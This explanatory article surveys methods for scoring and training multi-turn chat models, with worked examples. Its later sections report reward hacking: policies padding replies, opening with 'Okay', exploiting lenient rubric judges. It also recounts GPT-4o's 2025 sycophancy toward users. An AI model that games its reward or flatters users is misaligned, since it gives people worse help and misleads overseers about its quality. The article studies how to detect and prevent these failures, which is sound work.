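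After correction with a few human labels, GPT-4o-mini rated the interviews more accurately than the more expensive Claude 3.5 did without correction. A few labels can therefore save money, but a fair comparison of the two models would correct both. Having the system audit its own ratings had mixed results and often changed ratings that were already accurate.

A correction that only stretches or shifts the scale can't improve pairwise accuracy, because the higher score remains higher. If the judge scores the fern conversation with the faulty note higher, it will still do so after the correction. Fixing such mistakes requires better training pairs or a different scorer. The developer also has to test the correction on conversations that weren't used to fit it. Luo and Gao recommend measuring the scorer again whenever the product, its users, the guidelines or the judge's underlying model changes,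 since any of these changes can alter the scorer's error rates.

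## Using the scores to improve a model

A scorer can rank two models correctly and still be wrong about many single conversations. Those errors matter more when a developer uses the scores to improve a model, because each score then affects which replies the model gives. Best-of-N selection takes the least compute and doesn't change the model's weights. Training on preference pairs and reinforcement learning both change the weights, and reinforcement learning takes the most compute because the model has to hold new conversations throughout training.

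### Choosing the best reply at every turn

In best-of-N selection, the policy writes *N* replies to each user message, the scorer rates each one together with the conversation so far, and the user sees only the highest-scoring reply.

With *N* candidate replies per turn, a conversation of *T* turns takes *NT* policy replies and *NT* scorer calls. The three-turn conversations in *MUSIC*'s test used eight candidates and needed 24 scorer calls each; a 15-turn conversation would need 120. The developer avoids paying for a training run but pays for the extra replies and scorer calls in every conversation.

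Each extra candidate raises the expected best score by less than the one before. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of two replies scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four 1.03 and the best of eight 1.42. Selection also can't produce a reply that the policy never writes. If all eight notes for the neighbour tell him to let the fern dry out, the user gets a note with that bad advice, even if it is the most pleasant of the eight.

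### Turning scores into preference pairs

A developer can instead use the scores once, to make training data for direct preference optimization (DPO):

1. Take a conversation up to one of the user's messages and have the policy write two or more replies.
2. Score each reply, or continue the conversation from each and score the finished conversations.
3. Mark the highest-scoring candidate as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
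4. Train the policy on many such pairs.

The DPO loss for one pair is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(a_c \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(a_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(a_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

π is the probability the policy gives a reply, π₀ is that probability before training, *a*꜀ is the chosen reply and *a*ᵣ is the rejected one. The constant β controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. This is the Bradley-Terry loss from the first section, with the change in a reply's probability in place of its score. The loss uses only the order of the two scores, so a pair that scored 0.9 and 0.2 counts as much as one that scored 0.51 and 0.50.

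The conversation history before the pair also matters. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs from four sources. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct simulated the user where needed, and the reward model ArmoRM provided the scores. GPT-4 compared each trained model with the original in 500 five-turn conversations.

| Source of the pairs | Win rate at turn 1, % | Win rate at turn 5, % | Average over five turns, % |
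|---|---|---|---|
| Last replies and histories from an existing dataset | 51.2 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| The policy's last replies to histories from the dataset | 56.2 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| The policy's replies at any turn of those histories, each continued to the end | 57.4 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| The policy's last replies in its own conversations | 56.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 |

Only the model trained on its own conversations still beat the original at the fifth turn, though by less than the margin of error of about 4.4 points. Gao and colleagues attribute the advantage to covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations that occur in training and those that occur in use. A model trained on another model's conversation histories is never trained to continue from its own earlier replies, including the bad ones. Replacing the dataset's histories with the model's own also raised the average win rate under the two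 other training methods they tried.

In their survey, Li and colleagues describe extensions of DPO that use whole conversations as the chosen and rejected items. Training then favours every reply in the chosen conversation, even replies that made the conversation worse.

### Reinforcement learning with a simulated user

Reinforcement learning keeps the histories up to date by generating new conversations after every change to the policy:

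1. The policy and a user simulator hold several conversations from the same starting point, such as a user's goal or opening message.
2. The scorer gives each finished conversation one score.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score to get the conversation's advantage.
4. Training makes the replies in conversations with a positive advantage more likely and those in conversations with a negative advantage less likely.
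5. The updated policy starts again with new conversations.

In symbols, for a group of *G* conversations with scores *R*₁ to *R*ᴳ:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

If four conversations starting from the same request score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, subtracting their average of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. This subtraction is the main idea of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which usually also divides the results by the group's standard deviation. It keeps a difficult request from counting against the policy, because each conversation is compared only with the policy's other attempts at that request. But if all four conversations get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

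Suh and colleagues trained their assistants this way, in conversations of up to five turns. The LLM judges had access to the simulated user's goal, but the assistant had to find it out during the conversation. If each of the 102,400 rollouts in the earlier training example were a five-turn conversation, the run would need 512,000 assistant replies and as many user messages. The scorer would still run only 102,400 times, so generating the conversations would probably take much more compute than scoring them.

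GRPO with one score per conversation applies the same advantage to every reply in that conversation. Suppose the assistant misunderstood the user in the second turn of the conversation that scored 0.9, but the user explained again and the rest went very well. The advantage of +0.4 makes the misunderstanding more likely, along with the good replies. Similarly, a good opening reply in the worst conversation becomes less likely.

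Over enough conversations, these errors average out. If a certain kind of reply lowers the final score by 0.1 on average and scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.25, detecting the effect 80% of the time takes about 100 conversations with such a reply and 100 without. Long conversations make this harder because more replies contribute to each score. Even so, *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trains a model's social skills by having it play every participant, with a single reward at the end of each conversation.

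### Working out which reply earned the score

For maths problems, researchers have addressed credit assignment by scoring each step, in some cases using up to 800,000 human labels. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) notes that this success depends on the steps being verifiable. In a conversation, no program can verify whether the assistant was right to ask about the soil before giving advice.

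One alternative is to train a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well the conversation will end from each point. A reply earns credit if the conversation turns out better than the critic estimated. *Turn-PPO* (2025) treats each complete reply, rather than each token, as one action. But a critic is usually another large model, which takes up memory and can make training less stable. CollabLLM's continuation score needs no critic, but it requires several new continuations for every candidate reply.

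Gao and colleagues' own method, REFUEL, is an early attempt to get the same information from only two conversations. After the policy finishes a conversation with the simulated user, the program returns to a random turn, has the policy write another reply and runs the conversation to the end again. Both versions have the same history up to that turn, so the difference between their scores estimates how much better one reply was than the other. The estimate is noisy, because the later turns also differ by chance, but it is correct on average. Training minimises:

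$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(a' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a' \mid x)}\right] - (R - R')\right)^2$$

The two replies are *a* and *a′*, and the conversations that followed them scored *R* and *R′*. The constant η sets the size of the change. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.5 and η is 1, the goal of training is to multiply the odds of the first reply over the second by *e*^0.3, or about 1.35. Unlike DPO, REFUEL makes a larger change when the scores are further apart.

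| Win rate against the original model, % | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL, 8B | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Best DPO version, 8B | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

REFUEL did best in the later turns, where credit assignment matters most. Gao and colleagues emphasise that their small model outperformed one almost nine times its size in long conversations, but it did so only in the fourth and fifth turns, by three to four points, and the larger model had the better average.

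### Dividing the score among the replies

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, take the credit for each reply from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each player receives the average amount they add to the payoff over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are an agent's replies in one conversation:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

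*S* contains the replies that come before reply *i* in a given order, and *v*(*S*) is the value of a conversation that keeps only those replies. To estimate this value, the program deletes the other replies and the partner's responses to them. It then has two LLMs continue the remaining conversation to its end twice, and averages the scores.

Three replies can be ordered in six ways. In Feng and colleagues' example, the second reply adds 1.2 points in the two orders where it comes first, 0.8 or 1.0 when it comes after one other reply, and 0.6 in the two orders where it comes last. Its average contribution across the six orders is 0.9 points.

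In another example, Mia wants to finish a video game while Benjamin wants help with a speech. The value is 5.0 with none of Mia's four replies and 8.0 with all of them. The Shapley values of the four replies are 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which add up to the difference of 3.0. Mia's third reply has the highest Shapley value because it proposes a definite deal, in which she will finish in five minutes and then write a detailed outline. Feng and colleagues rescale these values to between 0 and 10 and train a reward model to predict them from the history and the reply. The reward model then scores replies during reinforcement learning without further simulation.

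The rescaling gives Mia's closing reply a 0, although it improved the conversation slightly. If applied to every conversation, it would also give the best reply in a terrible conversation a 10. Contradictions cause a different problem. Suppose two replies lower a conversation's score by 0.6 points when both are present, because they contradict each other, but don't change it when either is missing. The Shapley value deducts 0.3 from each, even if the first was correct. In the fern conversation, the good watering advice would lose points for contradicting the neighbour's note, unless the scorer also took into account that the note was wrong by itself.

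Labelling takes a lot of computation. For a conversation with eight replies, the program samples 98 combinations and runs 196 continuations. Feng and colleagues also give a total of 196 continuations for 16 replies, but their formula would require 388. They say that labelling and training the reward model together take about 20 hours on two A100 graphics processors. A developer does this only once, before reinforcement learning begins.

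Feng and colleagues tested the method on SOTOPIA, a set of role-played situations in which each participant has a private goal. On the 14 hardest situations, with GPT-4o as the partner, their seven-billion-parameter model scored 7.18 out of 10 for reaching its goal. Sotopia-RL, which uses an LLM to divide the final score among the replies, scored 6.68. They call this 7.5 per cent gain an improvement over the strongest baseline, but another method in the same comparison scored 6.87, and the gain over that method is 4.5 per cent. Their model scored 6.89 when trained with simulated continuations but no Shapley values, and 6.96 with Shapley values but no continuations, so each part seems to help.

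GPT-4o also wrote the conversations used for training and judged the results. In a separate check on the same 14 situations, five human experts considered SAVOIR's division of credit fairer in 67.1 per cent of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's fairer in 15.7 per cent.

### Training on single replies with long-term scores

A company with real users may not need to simulate the rest of the conversation at all. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, turn multi-turn training into a series of single-turn problems:

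1. Deploy the policy and record complete conversations with their outcomes, such as whether the user's problem was solved.
2. Label each reply with the outcome, reduced a little for every turn that came after it.
3. Train a model, *Q*, to predict the label from the history and the reply.
4. Have the policy write several replies to each recorded history, score them with *Q* and apply ordinary single-turn GRPO.
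5. Deploy the new policy and repeat.

If a three-turn conversation ends with a reward of 0.8 and the discount is 0.9 per turn, its replies get labels of 0.65, 0.72 and 0.8. A poor second reply in a successful conversation still gets a high label. But *Q* is also trained on conversations in which similar replies led to failure, so its prediction moves towards the average result. GRPO then uses *Q* to score each candidate reply separately, instead of giving a whole conversation one advantage.

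Jiang and colleagues prove that if the new policy's replies have at least as high an expected *Q* as the old policy's at every point, its expected result over whole conversations is at least as good. The proof assumes that *Q* is exact. In practice, *Q* is reliable only for replies like those in the recorded conversations, and it assumes that the old policy will write the later replies, so it becomes outdated when the policy changes. Shani and colleagues blamed outdated values for their baseline's weak results. In this method, a new round of deployment updates the values.

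The experiments used six negotiation games, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct playing both the agent and its partner. Each of the four rounds produced 400 conversations. The table shows results in new situations, discounted so that a good deal counts for more when the agent reaches it early.

| Game | Original model | GRPO without later turns | Best of five other methods | Jiang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
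| Selling an item on Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Negotiating a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Agreeing on a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The new method did best in five games, but in the Craigslist game it hardly improved on GRPO that ignored later turns. The largest gain over that baseline came in the game of dividing books, hats and balls, where the trained agent revealed its own preferences less often and gave up items it valued less to get those it valued more. The agents also reached agreement sooner. Faster agreement alone would raise a discounted result, but the final deals also improved in all six games.

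The experiments used an LLM partner in place of real users, so they don't show how well the method works after a real deployment. The method also needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds and an outcome that the company can observe. For example, a company could record whether a customer bought something, but it would rarely learn whether a customer's fern survived.

### Meta's chatbots in production

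Meta uses a similar cycle of deployment and retraining for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, starting from Llama 3.1 70B. The main reward comes from a Bradley-Terry preference model trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. Its input is the character's description and the conversation so far, but it scores only the latest reply. Reinforcement learning also works on single replies to fixed conversation histories. This avoids the need for simulated users, but a reply gets no direct credit for its effect on later turns.

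Smaller models predict, for example, whether users will send another message within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues use two of these models, alongside the preference model, to choose training examples with a version of best-of-N selection. The policy writes several replies to a real message, and the best one becomes an example to imitate if its score passes a threshold.

They decided not to use the behaviour models as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often gave their thumbs-up to the answer that followed a clarifying question, not to the question itself, so the thumbs-up model scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. This is the same bias as in the brown-leaf example, but here it comes from users' own reactions.

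Before a release, the preference model compares the new version's replies with the old version's on conversations kept out of training. A second preference model, which reads both replies together, makes the same comparison. Annotators' preferences change as the product changes, so the preference models need regular updates. One preference model correctly predicted only 54.6 per cent of choices in the next batch of interactive chats. Its successor, which had trained on that batch, predicted 66.9 per cent.

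Live tests then compare versions on randomly chosen users for seven days. Several of these tests bear on the methods described above:

- Training on histories from the latest version instead of earlier ones raised depth of engagement by 10.6 per cent and breadth by 1.6 per cent, which fits Gao and colleagues' account of covariate shift.
- GRPO raised breadth by 1.5 per cent more than a form of DPO that generates new pairs during training. Nie and colleagues think this is because GRPO uses the scores of all the replies.
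- Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

The exception was version 12, which left breadth unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9 per cent, although the preference model had favoured its replies to real users' messages in 70.7 per cent of comparisons. On internal test conversations, its win rate was only 43.7 per cent. Nie and colleagues now treat a gap like this, or a win rate above 65 per cent, as a warning of overfitting.

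Breadth is the average share of periods during the week in which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Random assignment makes these measures good evidence that a new version changed people's behaviour, which no offline score can provide. But depth can rise without anyone talking for longer. Suppose 100 devoted users spend 60 minutes each and 100 casual users spend 10, so depth is 35 minutes. If a new version drives away half the casual users, depth rises to about 43 minutes. Breadth would fall, so a developer has to look at both measures together.

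Neither measure shows whether the replies were true, consistent or good for the user. An assistant that solved the fern problem in one turn would score lower on depth than one that took five. Seven days is also too short to show whether people later regret the time they spent. Meta's other results were mixed. Before and around the launch, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent, according to an LLM judge. But version 7 scored 50.5 per cent on a test of difficult maths, compared with 68.0 for the Llama model it came from. Part of the later growth in engagement came from image generation, not the reward models.

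### When simulated users are too easy

Most developers don't have Meta's traffic, so they have to train with simulated users. A simulator that makes every conversation slightly easier does little harm in GRPO, because raising all the scores in a group by 0.1 leaves the advantages unchanged. It does harm when it raises the scores of bad conversations more than those of good ones.

A simulator's patience has this effect. Suppose the four conversations that scored 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 involved demanding users. A patient simulator that keeps explaining until the assistant succeeds might raise the scores to 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The best conversation's advantage then falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and training does much less to discourage mistakes that real users wouldn't tolerate. Discounting later turns restores some of the difference. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, a success in the second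 turn is worth 0.9 and one in the fifth only 0.66.

Simulated users also tend to be too agreeable. Zhou and colleagues found that when an agent makes a mistake, LLM simulators often quietly try something else where people would object. A policy trained with them therefore gets little practice handling complaints, and the scorer has fewer signs that anything went wrong. Simulators that also rate the conversation rate it too generously. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18 per cent of the scale.

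Clear and predictable messages also limit what the policy can learn. Suh and colleagues argue that a role-playing LLM produces a few familiar kinds of conversation, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the untrained one in 55.4 per cent of comparisons, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat it in 68.4 per cent. This test favours the fine-tuned simulator because WildBench and the fine-tuning data both come from WildChat, but real people also preferred the assistant trained with it.

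A stronger LLM isn't necessarily a more realistic simulated user. Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between general ability and realism outside the GPT series, and they cite a 2025 finding by Naous and colleagues that better assistants don't make better simulators. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks. Overall, the simulators missed some common human behaviours and showed some that people don't.

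Changing the partner can also shrink a method's advantage. SAVOIR's lead over Sotopia-RL was 0.50 points with GPT-4o as the partner but only 0.10 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The comparison of 24 simulators suggests pairing simulators that cover different kinds of behaviour. For the fern assistant, a developer could pair a simulator that answers every question with one that ignores some questions, complains about mistakes and leaves after two bad replies. The developer could use recorded conversations to decide how often each kind of user should appear.

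## Detecting when a rising score hides worse conversations

Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including responses the scorer mistakenly rates highly. The score can therefore keep rising while the conversations get worse, and a developer who watches only the score won't notice.

### How training finds a scorer's errors

If a reply's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread, the scorer picks the better of two replies 75 per cent of the time. When it picks the best of eight, half of the winner's expected lead in score over the average reply is error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that the number of candidates, *N*, measures selection pressure, because more candidates push the selection further into the tail of high scores. Training a model on these scores creates the same kind of pressure.

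In this example, the replies still improve, but only half as much as their scores do. They get worse once the easiest remaining ways to raise the score also harm the reply, such as adding padding that the scorer counts as thoroughness.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set gives little warning that a rising score is hiding worse conversations, because the test replies don't change as the policy does. Suppose the reward model slightly overrates replies that begin with "Okay", and so picks the wrong reply in one test pair out of a hundred. Correcting the error would raise accuracy by one point, which is less than the margin of error of most tests, but the policy can begin every reply with "Okay" and raise its score without improving the conversation.

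Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI company's first open-weight language model, gives an approximate formula for how such a habit spreads during GRPO:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2k\,g\,p(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the share of replies with the habit, and *L* is its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The advantage *g* is how much the habit raises the score, in standard deviations within a group, and *k* is a constant that sets the speed of learning. A habit found in 1 per cent of replies gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them, so it can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. Reflection fitted *k* on one run and measured *p* and *g* on a few dozen groups before training. It reports that the formula predicted whether a bad habit would spread or die out under different rewards.

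### A counselling assistant that learned to say "Okay"

Baldo and colleagues trained their counselling assistant with the reward model based on psychologists' preferences, for 200 steps of 512 rollouts each. The prompts came from 10,000 private samples of counselling conversations. Their outside measure was MindEval, in which the assistant counsels 50 simulated patients for ten turns each. GLM 5.2, a large open model, played the patients and acted as the judge, rating each conversation from 1 to 6 on five qualities.

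They also trained a model to write short stories, with a reward model trained on human preferences and a separate writing benchmark scored out of 100. The table compares training on the reward model alone with training with their method, Dynalize. The reward-model scores are averages over the last quarter of training.

| Measure | Reward model alone | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling: best MindEval score | 3.69 | 3.92 |
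| Counselling: final MindEval score | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Counselling: reward-model score | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Stories: best benchmark score | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories: final benchmark score | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Stories: reward-model score | 12.19 | 10.93 |

In both tasks the model with the higher reward-model score did worse on the benchmark.

When the assistant was trained with the reward model alone, the share of its counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. When one client said that irritation had taken over, it opened with "Okay", recapped the client's week at length and offered three exercises. The assistant trained with Dynalize asked what the client had done and felt as the irritation built up. In the story-writing task, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The reasoning that the model wrote before each story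 also became repetitive, although the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

About half of the decline on MindEval came from the score for natural language, meaning language free of templates and repeated phrases. That score fell from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52 late in training, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. A scorer that reads only one reply can hardly detect this change, because a phrase like "Okay" is harmless until the assistant keeps repeating it.

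### How Dynalize works

Dynalize keeps the reward model and adds a list of penalties that changes during training:

1. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores and the current penalties. Labels show whether each rollout scored above or below its group's average.
2. It looks for faults in the higher-scoring replies, since training already discourages the others. It needs evidence from at least two groups to propose a penalty.
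3. A second check discards proposals that repeat an existing penalty, and at most one new penalty joins the list.
4. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every rollout against the whole list in one pass.
5. The program subtracts the penalties from the reward-model score and trains the policy on the result.
6. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled rollouts triggers it any more.

The reward for a reply *y* to a conversation *x* at step *t* is:

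$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

*B*ₜ is the current list, *h*ⱼ is 1 if the reply shows fault *j* and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. A reply that scores 2.0 but triggers three penalties gets a reward of 0.5, so it now ranks below a plainer reply that scores 1.2 and triggers none.

The search for new penalties runs in the background, so it doesn't slow training, but checking every rollout takes extra compute. The method also can't act until a fault has appeared, so "Okay" spread just as it had without Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered it. By the end of training, the replies showed fewer than two of the 20 listed faults on average, compared with more than four for the assistant trained on the reward model alone.

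The list of penalties is debatable. Five of the 20 concern explanations of why an exercise works or why a symptom matters, so one such explanation could lower the score by more than half a point despite the check for duplicates. But some clients want to know why they should do an exercise.

GLM 5.2 also wrote the penalties, so its preferences could have influenced both the training and the result. Baldo and colleagues had two other LLMs judge the same conversations. Dynalize's lead late in training was 0.46 points under one and 0.64 under the other, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2. These results make a bias in the ratings less likely, although GLM 5.2 still played the patients in those conversations. The largest lead, 1.14 points, was again for natural language, the quality closest to what many of the penalties target.

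### Two remedies that didn't prevent hacking

The assistant had trained on single replies to existing conversations, so it never had to continue a conversation that contained its own formulaic replies. Baldo and colleagues thought longer rollouts might help, because the reward model might give a fourth "Okay" a lower score if the history already contained three. They had DeepSeek 4.1 Flash play the patient and let the assistant write up to four replies per rollout. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the rollout's reward was the average of these scores.

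MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept rising. Some faults recurred, including asking several questions in one reply. With Dynalize, MindEval scores stayed high.

This result applies to the mean-over-replies score described earlier. Nobody tested whether a reward model trained to compare whole conversations would have detected the repetition, or whether the policy would have exploited other errors in that model.

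The other remedy was to correct the reward model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs from the rollouts, each with two replies to the same prompt. The chosen reply triggered no penalties and had a reward-model score in the top quarter. The rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original set of roughly 30,000 examples, trained a new reward model and started the policy's training again. MindEval scores still peaked and then declined, and most of the newly discovered faults differed from the earlier ones.

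The old reward model had been right on 78.48 per cent of its test set, and the new one on 78.61 per cent. These scores did not reveal that the models had different weaknesses or that a policy would exploit both.

The experiments cover one kind of multi-turn conversation, and the report gives one training curve for each condition. Other researchers can't repeat the counselling runs exactly, because the conversations and the reward model are private. LLMs supplied every benchmark rating, so clients or psychologists still need to confirm the decline.

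### When people judged the result

In a smaller experiment, people did judge the result. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. User simulators do the same task, so the simulated users described earlier could fail in the same ways.

They first checked possible criteria for an LLM judge against human ratings of 50 examples. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, scores on whether a reply had the right intention and style had correlations of only 0.34 and 0.35 with human ratings, so they dropped both criteria. They kept similarity of meaning to the real reply and completeness of information, which had correlations above 0.5.

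Claude was too expensive for training, so another copy of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct served as the judge after its scores were found to correlate above 0.5 with Claude's. This is a weak guarantee that Qwen's scores agree with people's. If Qwen's correlation with Claude and Claude's with people were both exactly 0.5, Qwen's correlation with people could be anything from −0.5 to 1.

In the table, the judge's reward has a maximum of 2. The log-probability measures how likely the model is to produce the real human reply, and values closer to zero mean more likely. The last column gives the results from two people who compared the model's reply with the real one in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which.

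| Training | Judge's reward | Log-probability of the real reply | Model's reply preferred, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5 |
| Judge, without reasoning | 1.4 | −4.4 | 0 |
| Judge, with reasoning | 1.8 | −10.2 | 0 |
| Imitating real replies | – | −1.72 | 47.25 |
| Predicting real replies, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75 |

The models trained on the judge's scores won none of their comparisons, while the untrained model won more than a third. The trained models wrote very long replies, repeated earlier messages word for word, asked needless questions and listed several possible answers in parentheses. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some simpler tricks and added a measure of length, but other tricks took their place. Reasoning before each reply raised the judge's reward further but also lowered the likelihood of the real replies further.

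In this experiment, checking the criteria against people's judgments before training was not enough to prevent the failure. However, a three-billion-parameter judge is easy to fool, and the same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a policy would exploit a strong judge.

### Rubrics can fail in two ways

Written criteria are easier to inspect than a preference model, but a policy can exploit them too. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate mistakes in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong LLM to check replies against the criteria. A reference panel of three frontier models from different companies then checked the same replies.

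At each check, 25 steps apart, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected before. They measured how much of this new credit was undeserved:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

| Measure, % | GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) |
|---|---|---|
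| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9 | 92.1 |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8 | 92.1 |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39 to 65 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63 to 75 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

A judge agreed with the panel on more than four in five medical criteria, but it was wrong about most of the credit the policy gained late in training. A judge's accuracy on ordinary replies can therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the points a policy has just learned to win.

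Both judges made similar mistakes. They accepted replies that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. For a criterion such as "tells the neighbour to keep the soil moist and to check it every three days", a lenient judge might accept a note that mentions only the three days.

Even with the strong judge, training improved the medical model's results on the rubric but made its replies worse overall, according to the panel. The panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without the rubric. Training had made the replies more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded a reply for containing something, and less than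 9 per cent depended on whether its claims were true or whether it avoided something undesirable. The panel was made up of LLMs, so people might not have preferred the original by the same margin.

Adding up the criteria lets easy points make up for a critical failure, as with the friendly note that gives bad watering advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also warns about this. For prompts with many instructions, Reflection gives a reply a reward of 1 if it meets every required criterion and 0 otherwise. Reflection found that this produced more replies that fully succeeded than averaging did.

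A stronger judge can also show when to stop training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's replies to medical prompts from a different dataset. Claude cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, too much to grade every rollout. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

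Yang and colleagues compared the directions of the two curves rather than the distance between them, because a gap could exist without reward hacking if one judge were stricter. A fixed difference in strictness can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors could still change with the policy's style, so they also examined individual criteria and found that the replies were turning into templates of headings and lists.

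Their remedy, rubric dropout, leaves out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step. All replies to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria for a fair comparison, and a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer raises the score every time. Late in training, leaving out about half the criteria raised Claude's score by 2 points on medicine and 7 on science. But the best scores during training hardly changed. Dropout slowed the decline after the peak, so a developer who stops training at the peak would gain much less from it.

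Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the policy write replies with the rubric in its instructions, then calculated how likely it would be to write the same replies without it. This likelihood rises while the policy is learning to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's best score. This measure can't reveal gaps in the rubric, because the rubric defines what the policy is supposed to learn.

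In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so that they can identify when reward hacking begins and test an AI agent that looks for that point in training logs.

### When users reward flattery

In the previous examples, the scorer's ratings differed from those of a better judge of quality. A scorer trained on user approval can predict approval accurately and still reinforce the wrong behaviour, because people sometimes approve of flattery.

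On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it had become sycophantic. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked useful alone might have combined to cause the problem. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that together these changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal. OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so they may not be the only cause.

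OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release of a version of GPT‑4o that flattered users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that offline tests missed the flattery and that some testers found the model slightly "off". OpenAI had asked them to examine tone and style but hadn't specifically mentioned flattery. Users in live tests liked the new version, and their ratings persuaded the company to release it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with the model change over time.

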